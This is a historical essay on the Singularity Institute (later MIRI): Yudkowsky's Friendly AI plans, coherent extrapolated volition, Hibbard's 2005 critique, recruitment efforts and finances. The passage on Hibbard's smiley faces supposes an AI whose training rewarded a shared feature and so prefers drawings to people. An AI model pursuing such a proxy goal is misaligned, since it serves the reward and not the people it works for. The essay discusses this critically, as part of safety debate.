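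He still saw a role for testing. He expected programmers to tinker for years with the part of the AI that worked out what people wanted, and he said he would not trust any design until he saw that it worked. The mistakes had to show up while people could still switch the AI off. In 2004 he said that the technical side was hard and needed "actual math", but he did not explain what the designers would have to prove.

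The team could no longer build on the institute's earlier designs. Yudkowsky decided that his 2002 paper, which he had thought was about AI, was really about human psychology. In 2004 he wrote that his first theory of Friendliness had been "not even close", though he could see the beginnings of his new proposal in it.

In 2008 Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised an objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete AI design to work on. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness excluded many possible designs and was not a module to add to an AI, so research on it was already research on how to build AI. He added that nobody could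 see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals. This is a good argument against cutting corners, but it does not address the race, and Legg repeated that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to be first.

### The wish the AI was to carry out

In June 2004, Yudkowsky announced his answer to the second problem, what the AI should do. He first called it Collective Volition. In a notice on the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), he described it as what the AI was supposed to do "if the Singularity Institute can get it running". He soon renamed it coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. CEV specified a purpose for the AI, but the team would still have to work out how to write a program with that purpose.

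To explain volition, Yudkowsky imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

The AI would extrapolate the volition of all humanity, which means it would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

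A wish can change greatly under this procedure. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says he must because Steve hurts people. The AI examines a model of Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and invented the reason. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. The AI predicts that Fred will learn that no such beings exist, but that his wish to be free of hatred will still grow stronger. It therefore works out what Fred would want if he hated less, and finds that he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever considered it. The AI concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

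The AI gets its idea of a better Fred from Fred himself, not from an outside rule against murder. If he had wished to be more ruthless, and kept wishing it as he learnt more, the same procedure might have made him more committed to his plan. The AI would then have to rely on other people's volitions to count against his.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to track how far it had gone from what people actually said, which he called "distance". The distance is short for the boxes, because Fred would accept that correction at once. It is medium for Steve, because Fred would need a long education and a lot of argument before he came round. At long distance, the present Fred could not understand the conclusion at all. The AI would also measure "spread", which is how unpredictable a person's volition is, and "muddle", which is how far it contradicts itself. For example, a person's volition is muddled if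 they would refuse a banana when given one but complain if they didn't get one.

### When people disagree

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly and no strong opposition remained. It would consider how strong and clear those wishes were, as well as how many people held them. Yudkowsky suggested that a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent, but he gave no formula for weighing them.

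He also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to start it. Suppose the AI finds an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Two days after writing these rules, he decided that they belonged in a world people might choose to live in, not in the AI's starting instructions. If every change needed wide agreement, people might never be able to replace a bad first attempt by the programmers. He left both opinions in the text.

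Yudkowsky expected some disagreements to disappear once people knew the facts or thought for longer. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because hostile groups want opposite things, while the wishes of people like Gandhi reinforce each other. This was a guess about human nature. He had some evidence that most people want to be better, but he called it worthless.

Where disagreement remained, the AI was to keep humanity's options open. GreaterWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* quotes Yudkowsky's later explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of people's wishes that fit together, not that all their wishes must. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI was to leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down. The programmers could try another reasonable definition of "want", but three attempts were about the limit, because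 after that they would be picking a definition to get the answer they liked.

The AI might also find a cruel agreement. If 80 per cent of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to take all influence away from the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and refused to write a rule against it. At most, he would allow a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looked at the predicted outcome and answered yes or no. The judge or the programmers could switch the AI off before it acted but could not steer it.

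### Why the programmers could not use their own values

In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky had said he should decide how to program the last AI. By 2004 he thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. They might be wrong about morality without knowing it, as people in the past had been. A list of good principles would also leave out most of what people care about. And if the first team could write its values into the AI, everyone else would have a reason to fight over who that team was.

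Yudkowsky tested this by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda's programmers if they were building a superintelligence and were skilled, careful and afraid of making a terrible mistake. He could not persuade them to adopt his values, but he might persuade them to distrust their present opinions and ask what they, and everyone else in the world, would think if they knew more. They would want him to do the same, so he thought he had to follow that advice himself. For the same reason, he would not put a bill of rights into the starting program. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong.

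The programmers would still have a lot of influence, because they would have to decide what counted as a person's volition, how far to extrapolate it and whose minds to include. Yudkowsky admitted that handing the decision to humanity was itself a decision, and hoped that humanity could revise the programmers' choices. In a June 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list, he wrote that the collective volition might change its own procedure, or choose to write something other than a Friendly AI. But the first definition of what humanity wants would have to be good enough to produce a better one.

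### Hibbard's critique of 2005

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal was clearer than the guidelines he had attacked in 2003. The institute no longer relied on the undefined words he had complained about. But he still thought the institute was ignoring politics. He found it hard to imagine it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government to AI.

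Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, according to Hibbard, received that treatment. CEV was meant to produce an AI that serves everyone, but it did not deal with the danger that the government would seize the AI before it was finished.

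Hibbard also doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge. His best point is that if they did not, the institute's AI would shut down safely, and another group would then build an AI by some other method. Shutting down would keep the institute from causing a disaster, but the institute had based its plan on the belief that somebody else would cause one. Yudkowsky suggested that the team might try a second or third definition, but that helps only if there is time.

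Hibbard repeated two technical objections from 2003, one about the AI's values while it was still developing and the other about learning from reward. Yudkowsky's proposal had no detailed answer to either. Hibbard also accused the institute of assuming a "final" state of human history, which seems unfair because Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point that people could replace.

Another objection concerned the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would never change. Hibbard pointed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But the theorem does not prevent a proof about one particular program, and the designers could choose a program that made the proof possible. (MIRI later worked on a related difficulty, how an AI can trust a successor that reasons in the same way.)

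Hibbard preferred to train an AI to recognise human happiness and then learn behaviour that increased it over the long term. He thought it absurd that a superintelligence would confuse people with tiny smiley faces, when any human can tell them apart. He also noticed that Yudkowsky expected his own AI to detect when people would scream.

There seems to be no point-by-point reply to the critique, but Yudkowsky took up the smiley faces in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, where he quoted Hibbard's claim that such an AI would "certainly not be fooled". He had also told Hibbard that objections would come too late once the AI was superintelligent, because the smiley faces would vastly outnumber people's frowns. Hibbard was defending the AI's ability to recognise a person, while Yudkowsky was worried about its goals. An AI can tell a person from a drawing and still prefer drawings, if its training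 rewarded a feature they share. CEV has the same problem, because the programmers would still have to make the AI care about human volition rather than a crude imitation of it, and Yudkowsky put that among the parts he had yet to solve.

### Hard, but not beyond the institute

During these years, Yudkowsky accepted that Friendly AI was much harder than the founders had thought, but he did not yet accept that the Singularity Institute was unable to build it.

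A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes a message he wrote on 9 December 2002, around the time of his change of mind. He said he would like to see organisations work on human intelligence enhancement and would gladly give them his ideas, if anyone would spend at least $100 million a year on it. But nobody was paying enough attention, and computers kept getting faster, so the institute was working on AI. (He compared the two routes again in 2006.)

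In his 2004 proposal, the founder wrote that the technical challenge might be too hard and that some of the problems might be impossible or badly defined. But he also called the proposal a description of his "current plans" and said that a satisfactory first version was less impossible than it seemed. When a correspondent objected that an AI would solve humanity's problems from outside, he told her to assign the moral responsibility to the institute and its donors.

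The greater difficulty gave him another reason to continue. Friendly AI was hard for everyone, not just the institute, and he knew of no other project cautious enough to attempt it. He now thought the institute was less likely to succeed but more necessary. This change in his view explains why he stopped preparing to write code, but not why the institute later gave up its plan. His deeper pessimism of the 2020s came much later. In 2004 he thought the institute still needed money, people and a theory, and he expected to look for all of them.

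## 2003 to 2009: the search for Friendly AI programmers

According to a short summary in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman AI, on 30 April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. The summary also mentions his plans for a book on rationality to attract talent. The institute had a director within a year but was still looking for the programmers at the end of the decade.

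It had not been ready to use them in any case. In November 2002 Yudkowsky asked for help to continue his work in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. He claimed "substantial progress" on two early steps, building a movement and developing as much Friendly AI theory as possible in advance, but said that both needed much more work. The new director, Tyler Emerson, a specialist in fundraising and running non-profits, arrived in March 2004 to take charge of the movement. The institute expected him to bring together a larger community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. The contents list of its May bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), has three items about volunteers and one update on the AI project.

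### What a recruit had to be

Yudkowsky described the job on a wiki page called "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer". He wrote that some tasks had little to do with AI theory and that any good programmer could do them. He warned that competition would be tight for the few places that might be open to people who were not geniuses. For the other tasks, a programmer would need to understand the theory deeply just to see what the problem was.

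Any competent programmer could fix the slow program that searches the same list twice by writing a routine to store the first result, but only someone who understood the theory would see why the label "repetition" did not give the AI the concept of repetition.

By late 2009 Yudkowsky was looking for people with very rare abilities. A commenter on LessWrong, the discussion site he had founded that year, asked why the institute recruited there rather than at Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Yudkowsky replied that those places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted people from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the programming olympiads, other young stars, and experienced older ones. He hoped to get as much "diversity of genius" as he could in a very small group. Nobody yet had the professional skills he needed, so he looked for evidence that a person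 was talented and learnt fast. He thought it was impossible to write a job advertisement for such people.

Some invented figures illustrate how few people might have qualified. About 500 school students compete in the mathematical olympiad each year and roughly half win a medal, so ten years produce about 2,500 medallists. Suppose one in ten of them could learn to think well about AI, one in ten of those wanted to spend a career on Friendly AI, and one in ten of those were careful enough to trust. That leaves two or three people in the world. The institute could do little to increase the number of medallists, but it could hope to raise those fractions by teaching people to reason and persuading them that the problem mattered.

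A former computing olympiad competitor, by then a doctoral student, questioned the filter itself. He had found that skill at small contest problems did not necessarily carry over to research, which requires building up a body of work and guessing which directions will be productive. He had also met plenty of "deeply brilliant" people at Google, which was competing for much the same recruits with far more money.

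He suggested that the institute give lectures at the camps where countries train their olympiad teams. Someone, evidently from the institute, replied that an introduction from a former student would help. The institute knew people from the American mathematics and computing camps but apparently nobody from any other country's. More than six years after the first appeal for programmers, it was still working out how to meet the people it most wanted to recruit.

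### Why more people would not do

One reason for keeping the team small was the fear that a member would be careless. Yudkowsky had concluded that nobody should run a powerful AI until they knew it was safe, and a single colleague could break that rule by copying the program and running it early. If, for example, each member had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster this way, the total risk would be about 10 per cent for a team of five and 64 per cent for a team of fifty.

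Adding people to a team makes honest mistakes more likely to be caught. If each colleague has an even chance of noticing an error in somebody's code, four colleagues will all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. A larger team is therefore safer if other people must review every change, but more dangerous if one person can act alone. The institute worried a great deal about someone acting alone. Choosing members very carefully could reduce that danger, but it made the team even harder to fill.

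The other reason concerned ability. Michael Wilson, a researcher at the institute with Yudkowsky, argued in September 2005 that even one theorist who learnt from earlier successes and failures might be enough. He doubted the value of a large team of programmers, and quoted an engineer he respected as saying that really innovative software almost always comes from a "single mad genius". He wrote that general AI is very hard to understand, even harder to explain, and difficult to divide into modules for different people to write.

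If Wilson was right about modules, the members of a larger team would spend much of their time explaining their work to each other. Five people who all have to understand each other's work form 10 pairs, while fifty people form 1,225. If the work can be divided, most of those pairs don't need to talk, because the programmers only have to agree on how their parts connect. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on the levels of the mind supports Wilson, because a programmer working on concepts would need to know a lot about the senses below them and the thoughts above them.

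*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a later LessWrong post, accepted part of this view, agreeing that doubling the number of researchers rarely solves a problem twice as fast and that progress probably depends more on time than on the number of researchers. But the post doubted that extra researchers add as little as Yudkowsky supposed, and suggested that people tend to give lone geniuses too much credit. Even small gains from adding researchers could matter in a race. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred would still work ten times as fast as one of the same ability.

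### Marcello Herreshoff and the Rubik's Cube

The institute found one person who very closely matched its description, Marcello Herreshoff. He had competed at national level in mathematics and computing olympiads, which was enough for Yudkowsky to consider him more closely. In an August 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described how he tested Herreshoff.

Yudkowsky asked Herreshoff how an AI might discover how to solve a Rubik's Cube. A programmer who already knows the method can easily write a program that solves the cube. The AI in the question starts with only the information that turning a face moves some coloured squares. It has to discover that certain sequences of turns move a few pieces and leave the rest in place, and then use each sequence as if it were a single move. Yudkowsky wanted to know how a program would come up with the idea of such a sequence.

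Herreshoff began to say that the AI would need "complexity" for various things. Yudkowsky told him not to use the word, because it gave no hint of what the program would do but could make a person feel they had answered the question. Yudkowsky later took him on as an apprentice, and they worked on AI theory together for a year. They often reached something they did not understand, and they agreed to call it "magic" so that they would not mistake a gap in the design for a part of it.

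Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not write an AI. Their joint paper, on how an AI could trust a successor that reasons in the same way, did not appear until 2013. The delay may reflect how hard the problem was, or how long it takes to train even a very able recruit. The institute had only one teacher, and a team of five or ten recruits like Herreshoff would have needed several.

In a 2009 paper, Peter de Blanc, another mathematician in the institute's circle, presented a result about the goals such an AI could have. In the usual theory, an AI judges an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. De Blanc showed that this sum may not exist.

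Suppose the first possibility has a probability of one half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If none of them is worth more than 1,000, they contribute at most 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the total can never exceed 1,000. But if the values alternate between bad and good and grow fourfold each time, as in −4, 16, −64 and 256, they contribute −2, 4, −8 and 16. The running total goes from −2 to 2 to −6 to 10 and keeps swinging more widely, so the AI cannot tell whether the action is good or bad on balance.

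De Blanc proved that, under certain assumptions, this happens for every course of action if the AI considers every possibility a computer could describe and can value outcomes without limit. The designers would therefore have to limit how much the AI can value an outcome or change how it weighs possibilities. This result constrains the design of a Friendly AI, but it is very far from a design. The work also did not need a secret team, since de Blanc published it.

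### The essays as a job advertisement

The book on rationality took much longer than Yudkowsky had planned in 2003, and it began as blog posts. The economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. For more than two years he wrote a series of essays there, which readers call the Sequences. He founded LessWrong in February 2009 and finished the series that April. Much of it is about ordinary reasoning, such as how to change one's mind by the right amount or notice when two people are arguing over the meaning of a word. It also contains most of his argument about AI.

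Yudkowsky turned his conversation with Herreshoff into one of these essays, which shows how writing could help with recruitment. While they were talking, he had noticed Herreshoff using an empty word in place of an explanation. An essay could teach thousands of people to catch the same mistake, and the few who took to this way of thinking might get in touch. In 2009, Yudkowsky told his critic that LessWrong was probably as close as one could get to a job advertisement.

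He also thought the essays would turn good people away from other AI projects, because an intelligent reader who finished the series should be able to recognise "mysterious answers" and reject those projects without further help. At first the site did this without mentioning AI, because its founders had asked members not to discuss AI or the Singularity until the end of April 2009. They didn't want one subject to take over the new forum, so its earliest members had to be attracted by other subjects.

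The writing took time away from research. In the summer of 2009, Yudkowsky worked on something related to his timeless decision theory, a set of rules for agents whose choices others can predict or copy. A computer program can easily be in that position. Suppose two identical programs each choose between taking £1 and giving the other £3. Under ordinary decision theory, each takes the £1, because its choice cannot affect what the other does. Under Yudkowsky's theory, each program treats its decision as the output of a calculation that its copy is also running, so each gives the other £3 and both end up with £3 instead of £1.

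A commenter asked where the mathematics for this was. Yudkowsky replied that writing it up for publication was a lower priority than the book. He said he could not say much about his work that summer, but would share any further progress if it was "not classified". Another commenter thought technical papers should come first, because the institute wanted one person in a million, and good papers seemed more likely than a book about rationality to attract such a person and keep their attention.

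That seems the stronger argument for mathematicians in particular. They judge each other by results, and most of Yudkowsky's public work was prose. He did not want to spend time on what he called appearances, and was happy for other people at the institute to write the papers. Wei Dai partly supported him, mentioning that a cryptographic design Dai had posted only on a mailing list and his home page had received more than eighty academic citations. But Dai could ignore academic status because he didn't need anyone's money, and he pointed out that the institute did.

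Yudkowsky wanted the essays to find people better than him at some of the work. In a 2011 interview, he said he planned to finish the book, study mathematics for at least a year, work on the decision theory of self-modifying programs, and then implement it and run the AI. When asked why he wanted to study mathematics, he cited "a sense of inadequacy."

### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

While Yudkowsky was writing his essays, the institute supported an AI project that broke nearly every rule of his plan. In September 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. Goertzel ran an AI company called Novamente and thought the way to understand general AI was to build it. The Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008) announced that the institute was sponsoring OpenCog, a free software framework that scientists and programmers could use to build "beneficial" AI programs and share them.

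OpenCog looked much like Aicore, the public project the institute had dropped in September 2000, and was even to include its own programming language. When a correspondent asked in July 2001 whether ten or twenty part-time volunteers could help, Yudkowsky replied that the institute might let outsiders develop tools. OpenCog went further and invited outsiders to help write the AI itself. In 2008, Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on free software, paid for 11 interns to work on OpenCog, more than twice as many people as the institute had listed on the Flare team.

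The institute had planned for a small private team to work out the theory first and keep dangerous results to itself. If OpenCog had produced a program that could improve itself, the careless developers the institute worried about could have downloaded it. OpenCog also depended on dividing an AI into parts that strangers could write, which Wilson had said would not work.

Goertzel accepted the risk because he expected people to learn about the ethics of AI by building simple systems, perhaps with the abilities of a toddler, and studying how they behaved. This approach makes sense only if takeoff is slow enough for people to apply lessons from one system to the next.

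Yudkowsky thought Goertzel was working on a different problem. In the 2009 discussion he said that building a general AI and building a Friendly one were "not on the same planet or even in the same galaxy". He said he would be surprised if Goertzel's project produced general AI at all, because writing code was easy and the first step was to know which code to write. Yudkowsky knew he could not yet write a Friendly AI himself, and saw no need to spend five years programming to find that out. By the *Timeline*'s dates, Goertzel was still doing research for the institute at the time, and he continued until 2010.

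The institute's official purpose had become broad enough to cover both Yudkowsky's work and Goertzel's. Until 2006 the institute stated on its tax forms that its mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it changed this to developing AI that was "safe, stable, and self-modifying", which Goertzel could also claim to be doing. Part of OpenCog's appeal may have been that it gave the institute some visible programming to support when Yudkowsky had none to show. The project does not seem to have brought anyone into the Friendly AI work, probably because people who enjoyed writing AI code had little reason to join a group that thought it was too early to write any.

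### Interns and visiting fellows

The institute also tried inviting promising people to stay. It started a summer intern programme in June 2008. Anna Salamon, one of the first interns, joined the research staff and co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risks from AI. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a large house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects and learn from one another.

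That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* announced that the institute would accept applicants all year round. The fellows received food, a room and their airfare, but no pay. An organiser wrote in the call that working with this group "felt like I was learning to think". Some fellows would research decision theory and what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Others would write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI takeoff might be, improve the LessWrong wiki, make videos about AI risk, or edit a website for forecasting the future.

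The call described the first group's research as covering the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". So the institute could divide at least some of the work, keeping the dangerous parts from its visitors. This let it try out many more people than it could trust with everything, but a fellow could do well all summer without showing whether he or she could do the job Yudkowsky most needed to fill.

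*Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, the call for summer 2010, offered visits of one week to three months, whereas Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky for a year. A week is long enough to find out whether someone is clever and pleasant to live with, but not whether they will stay careful through years of work on a program that could kill everyone.

These programmes and the essays brought the institute writers, organisers and researchers on the risks of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011, was running the institute by November. The institute was much better at attracting people who could explain why someone should build a Friendly AI than people who might be able to build one, probably because most of what it published was explanation, and readers who liked it were often good at explaining too.

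In February 2011 the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it was still trying to "lay the basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI. It said that once it had that groundwork and the right team, the project could cost several million dollars a year.

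## What the institute could afford

The project that the institute described to GiveWell in February 2011 would have cost several million dollars a year, far more than the institute's total income of $946,356 that year. So the simplest explanation for why it abandoned the plan is that it could not afford it.

In its first years the institute had very little beyond the Atkinses' start-up money and, from April 2001, other people's donations. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outside review of the institute's tax returns, found that it paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research from 2002 to 2005. For 2002, 2003 and 2004 the institute filed a short tax return meant for small charities. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in the news organisation ProPublica's database of charity finances, gives the form's current revenue limit as $200,000, and the limit was lower then.

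Larger donors arrived at the end of 2005. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, led a challenge to match donations up to $100,000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the challenge from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. If other donors gave the full amount, it raised $200,000 in two months, more than twice the roughly $95,000 the institute had at the start of 2006. In 2007 three people gave $323,000 between them: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000).

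| Year | Income | Spending | Researchers that donations could have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | under $200,000 a year | – | – |
| 2007 | at least $323,000 | – | – |
| 2009 | $631,794 | – | at most 4 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | 5 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | 4 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | 8 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | 11 |

The 2007 figure counts only the three large gifts. The institute's chief operating officer, Amy Willey, gave GiveWell the 2009 figure, and the rest come from ProPublica. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

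In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, nearly a fifth of its receipts for the year, and it was still taking legal action to recover the money in 2011. Its 2010 return implies that it began 2010 with only about $170,000. Without the theft, it might have had around $290,000. But the theft explains little about why the institute abandoned its plan, because the stolen money would have paid one more researcher for only a little over a year, and income rose by more than 40 per cent in 2010.

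Another matching challenge, for $125,000, ran over the winter of 2010 to 2011. The sponsors were Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who later chaired MIRI's board. The institute told GiveWell that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas, and had become a donor after failing to find one. It is hard to say how much either challenge added to donations, because some people who would have given anyway probably waited for the match.

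*Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a mid-2012 strategy post, groups the institute with non-profits that have "less than $1m/yr in funding". The institute's funding was below $1 million in 2011. Its income in 2012 was $1.6 million, but $332,324 of that came from selling assets, and donations only just passed $1 million.

### Where the money went

The yearly totals don't separate technical research from everything else. But GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky took notes on the institute's staff and their work in February 2011, and these allow a rough estimate.

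The institute put its spending at about $500,000 a year. It paid Yudkowsky about $80,000, its president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000, a total of $226,000. The visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. That left less than $100,000 for everything else.

Little of this paid anyone to design an AI. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals. Some of the fellows were working on decision theory and how to model friendliness, but also on why nobody has seen any sign of aliens.

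The share that went to technical research therefore depends on what counts:

- If the whole fellows' programme counts, the share is 36 per cent.
- If Yudkowsky's salary counts as well, it is 52 per cent, although he was mainly writing books.
- If only the cash stipends of Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk count, it is about 7 per cent. They received $1,500 a month each, plus room and board, and were preparing work for a conference on general AI.

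The $500,000 seems to leave out the institute's largest public activity, the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology that it had founded in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2010 the institute spent $644,669 and earned $158,891 from its programmes, probably nearly all of it from the Summit. Since the Summit made a small profit that year, subtracting its costs leaves spending of roughly $490,000, close to the figure the institute gave Karnofsky. With the Summit included, conferences took up about a quarter of all spending, and even the highest estimate for research falls to about 40 per cent.

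By 2010 attendees and sponsors were covering the Summit's costs, so it wasn't taking a quarter of the donors' money away from research. Donors had paid for it earlier. In 2007, when admission was free, it cost $101,577, almost a third of what the three large donors gave. The Summit also took up staff time, which the accounts don't measure.

### Enough for a small team

To estimate how many researchers the institute could have employed, suppose it had spent its donations on nothing but a research team and the minimum needed to run one. A director, an operations manager, an office and an accountant might have cost $200,000 a year at the institute's rates of pay. A researcher on Yudkowsky's salary of $80,000 would have cost about $100,000, after payroll taxes, insurance and a desk. In 2010 donors gave $756,002. Subtracting $200,000 and dividing by $100,000 gives five researchers, including Yudkowsky.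 (For 2009 the table uses total receipts, which include the Summit, so four is an upper limit.)

The result depends heavily on the salary assumed. In 2011 the same donations would have supported four people at Yudkowsky's salary, ten at Salamon's, or two at a cost of $200,000 each. The outside review warned that top programmers would be expensive, and pointed out that Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more writing software for a company. But someone the institute could trust with a world-altering AI would presumably not have taken the job for the salary.

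From about 2010, the institute could have paid for a team of roughly the size it wanted, if it had found people willing to work for the salary it paid its founder. If Michael Wilson was right that one good theorist might be enough, it could have afforded the team much earlier. It is not obvious why the institute thought the full project would cost several million dollars a year. At $100,000 each, $3 million would employ 28 researchers, far more than Yudkowsky wanted. The institute may have expected to pay much higher salaries or buy a lot of computing power.

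Karnofsky asked whether more money would let the institute do much more. It replied that it had no immediate plans for more funding, apart from Vassar's panel of experts and perhaps a better place to live and work. It liked to keep a small surplus in case it met "great people" it wanted to hire. This answer strongly suggests that lack of money was not the only thing keeping the institute from employing the team it needed.

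The 2012 post makes a stronger appeal for money. It lists a bookkeeper, a better website and an endowment to pay core researchers as uses for it, and adds that training mathematicians for the team would be expensive. Money could help the institute look for candidates and train them, but the post estimates that the number of people on Earth who already qualified "may be very close to 0".

In 2013, its first year as MIRI, the institute saved 59 per cent of its income. It spent about $301,000 on wages and ended the year with nearly $1.8 million, enough to cover two and a half years of spending at the 2013 rate. Some of this saving was prudent, because at the end of 2011 the institute had held less than six months' spending, too little to responsibly offer someone a career. More than $365,000 of its 2013 income also came from selling assets, which it could not count on doing every year. Even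 so, it could have afforded several more researchers and did not hire them.

Lack of money did make the plan harder in other ways. In the year before Karnofsky's interview, the institute raised $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000. If he had stopped giving, the institute would have lost between a third and a half of its income. A researcher might reasonably hesitate to leave a secure job for one that depended so heavily on one donor.

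The institute also ruled out one way of earning money. Karnofsky suggested that if its researchers had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would also show sceptical donors that the team was good. The institute said that releasing anything generally useful for building AI might help someone else build an unsafe one first. This worry was reasonable given its beliefs, but it left donors with little to judge the team by. Karnofsky said he was holding back until he saw some impressive achievements. The institute blamed its thin record partly on changes of direction, such as abandoning the programming language Flare.

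### When the money came

MIRI's income rose sharply over the next decade. Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose staff had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2013, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Its grants to MIRI totaled almost $15 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. People who had grown rich from cryptocurrency also gave large sums. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten donors who have each given at least $500,000, including Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, and two anonymous Ethereum investors.

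From 2017 to 2021 MIRI took in $49.8 million, about half of it in 2021 alone, and spent $26.4 million. That income was about five times the $10 million Yudkowsky had wanted in 1999 for development teams. MIRI spent between $6 million and $8 million each year from 2019 to 2021, at least as much as it had told GiveWell a Friendly AI project might cost.

It could also afford expensive programmers. In 2019 it paid one of them, Edward Kmett, $428,513, almost three times what it paid Yudkowsky. The institute also spent a larger share of its money on research than in 2011. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, another compilation of tax returns, shows that in 2022 MIRI had 32 employees and spent 67 per cent of its budget on its research programme.

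None of this produced a team that built an AI, but MIRI had not formally ruled out building one. Its 2022 tax return listed four purposes, the last of which was, "as necessary", to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Organisations often copy such wording from one year's form to the next, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at MIRI still intended. But donors who read it would have known that MIRI could spend their money on building an AI.

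Lack of money was probably not what kept MIRI from assembling a team after 2017. At the end of 2021 it had $29.6 million, enough to cover more than four years' spending. Donors had restricted the use of $14 million of that, but MIRI was free to use the rest. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) shows that it was still living partly on these savings in 2024, when donations had fallen below $600,000 and it had $15.2 million left.

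The later grants are weaker evidence of what the same money would have done fifteen years earlier, because by 2017 MIRI had turned to mathematical research and was not using them to try the old plan with a bigger budget. In 2005 even half a million dollars a year would have let the institute take on several apprentices like Marcello Herreshoff and pay the people who came to visit. Some of them might have become teachers themselves. But by then Yudkowsky had rejected his own designs and had no theory to give programmers. More money might have produced one sooner if other people could have helped him find it, but he and Wilson rather doubted that they could.

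Competing had also become more expensive. OpenAI started in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, twenty times the $49.8 million MIRI received in its five best years. MIRI's total was also only about one per cent of what Bill Hibbard had expected the decisive computers to cost. If a successful project needed money on this scale, MIRI was still much too poor in 2021, and the growth in its income had not brought it closer to its rivals.

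But this defence of the money explanation contradicts the institute's premise that AI mainly needed new ideas. If that premise was right, $26.4 million over five years was plenty for a few people to look for them, and the institute lacked ideas, or people able to have them. If AI mainly needed computers and large staffs, the institute had misjudged what it was trying to build and could not plausibly have raised enough from its donors. AI may have needed both, with the ideas coming first and the computers later, in which case MIRI never got far enough for the cost of the computers to stop it.

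## 2010 to 2012: the last attempts to assemble a team

Around 2011 the Singularity Institute tried to set up an in-house team to do whatever preliminary research might help a later attempt to build Friendly AI. The team would not have built an AI itself. It never started work, because the people the institute approached decided not to join.

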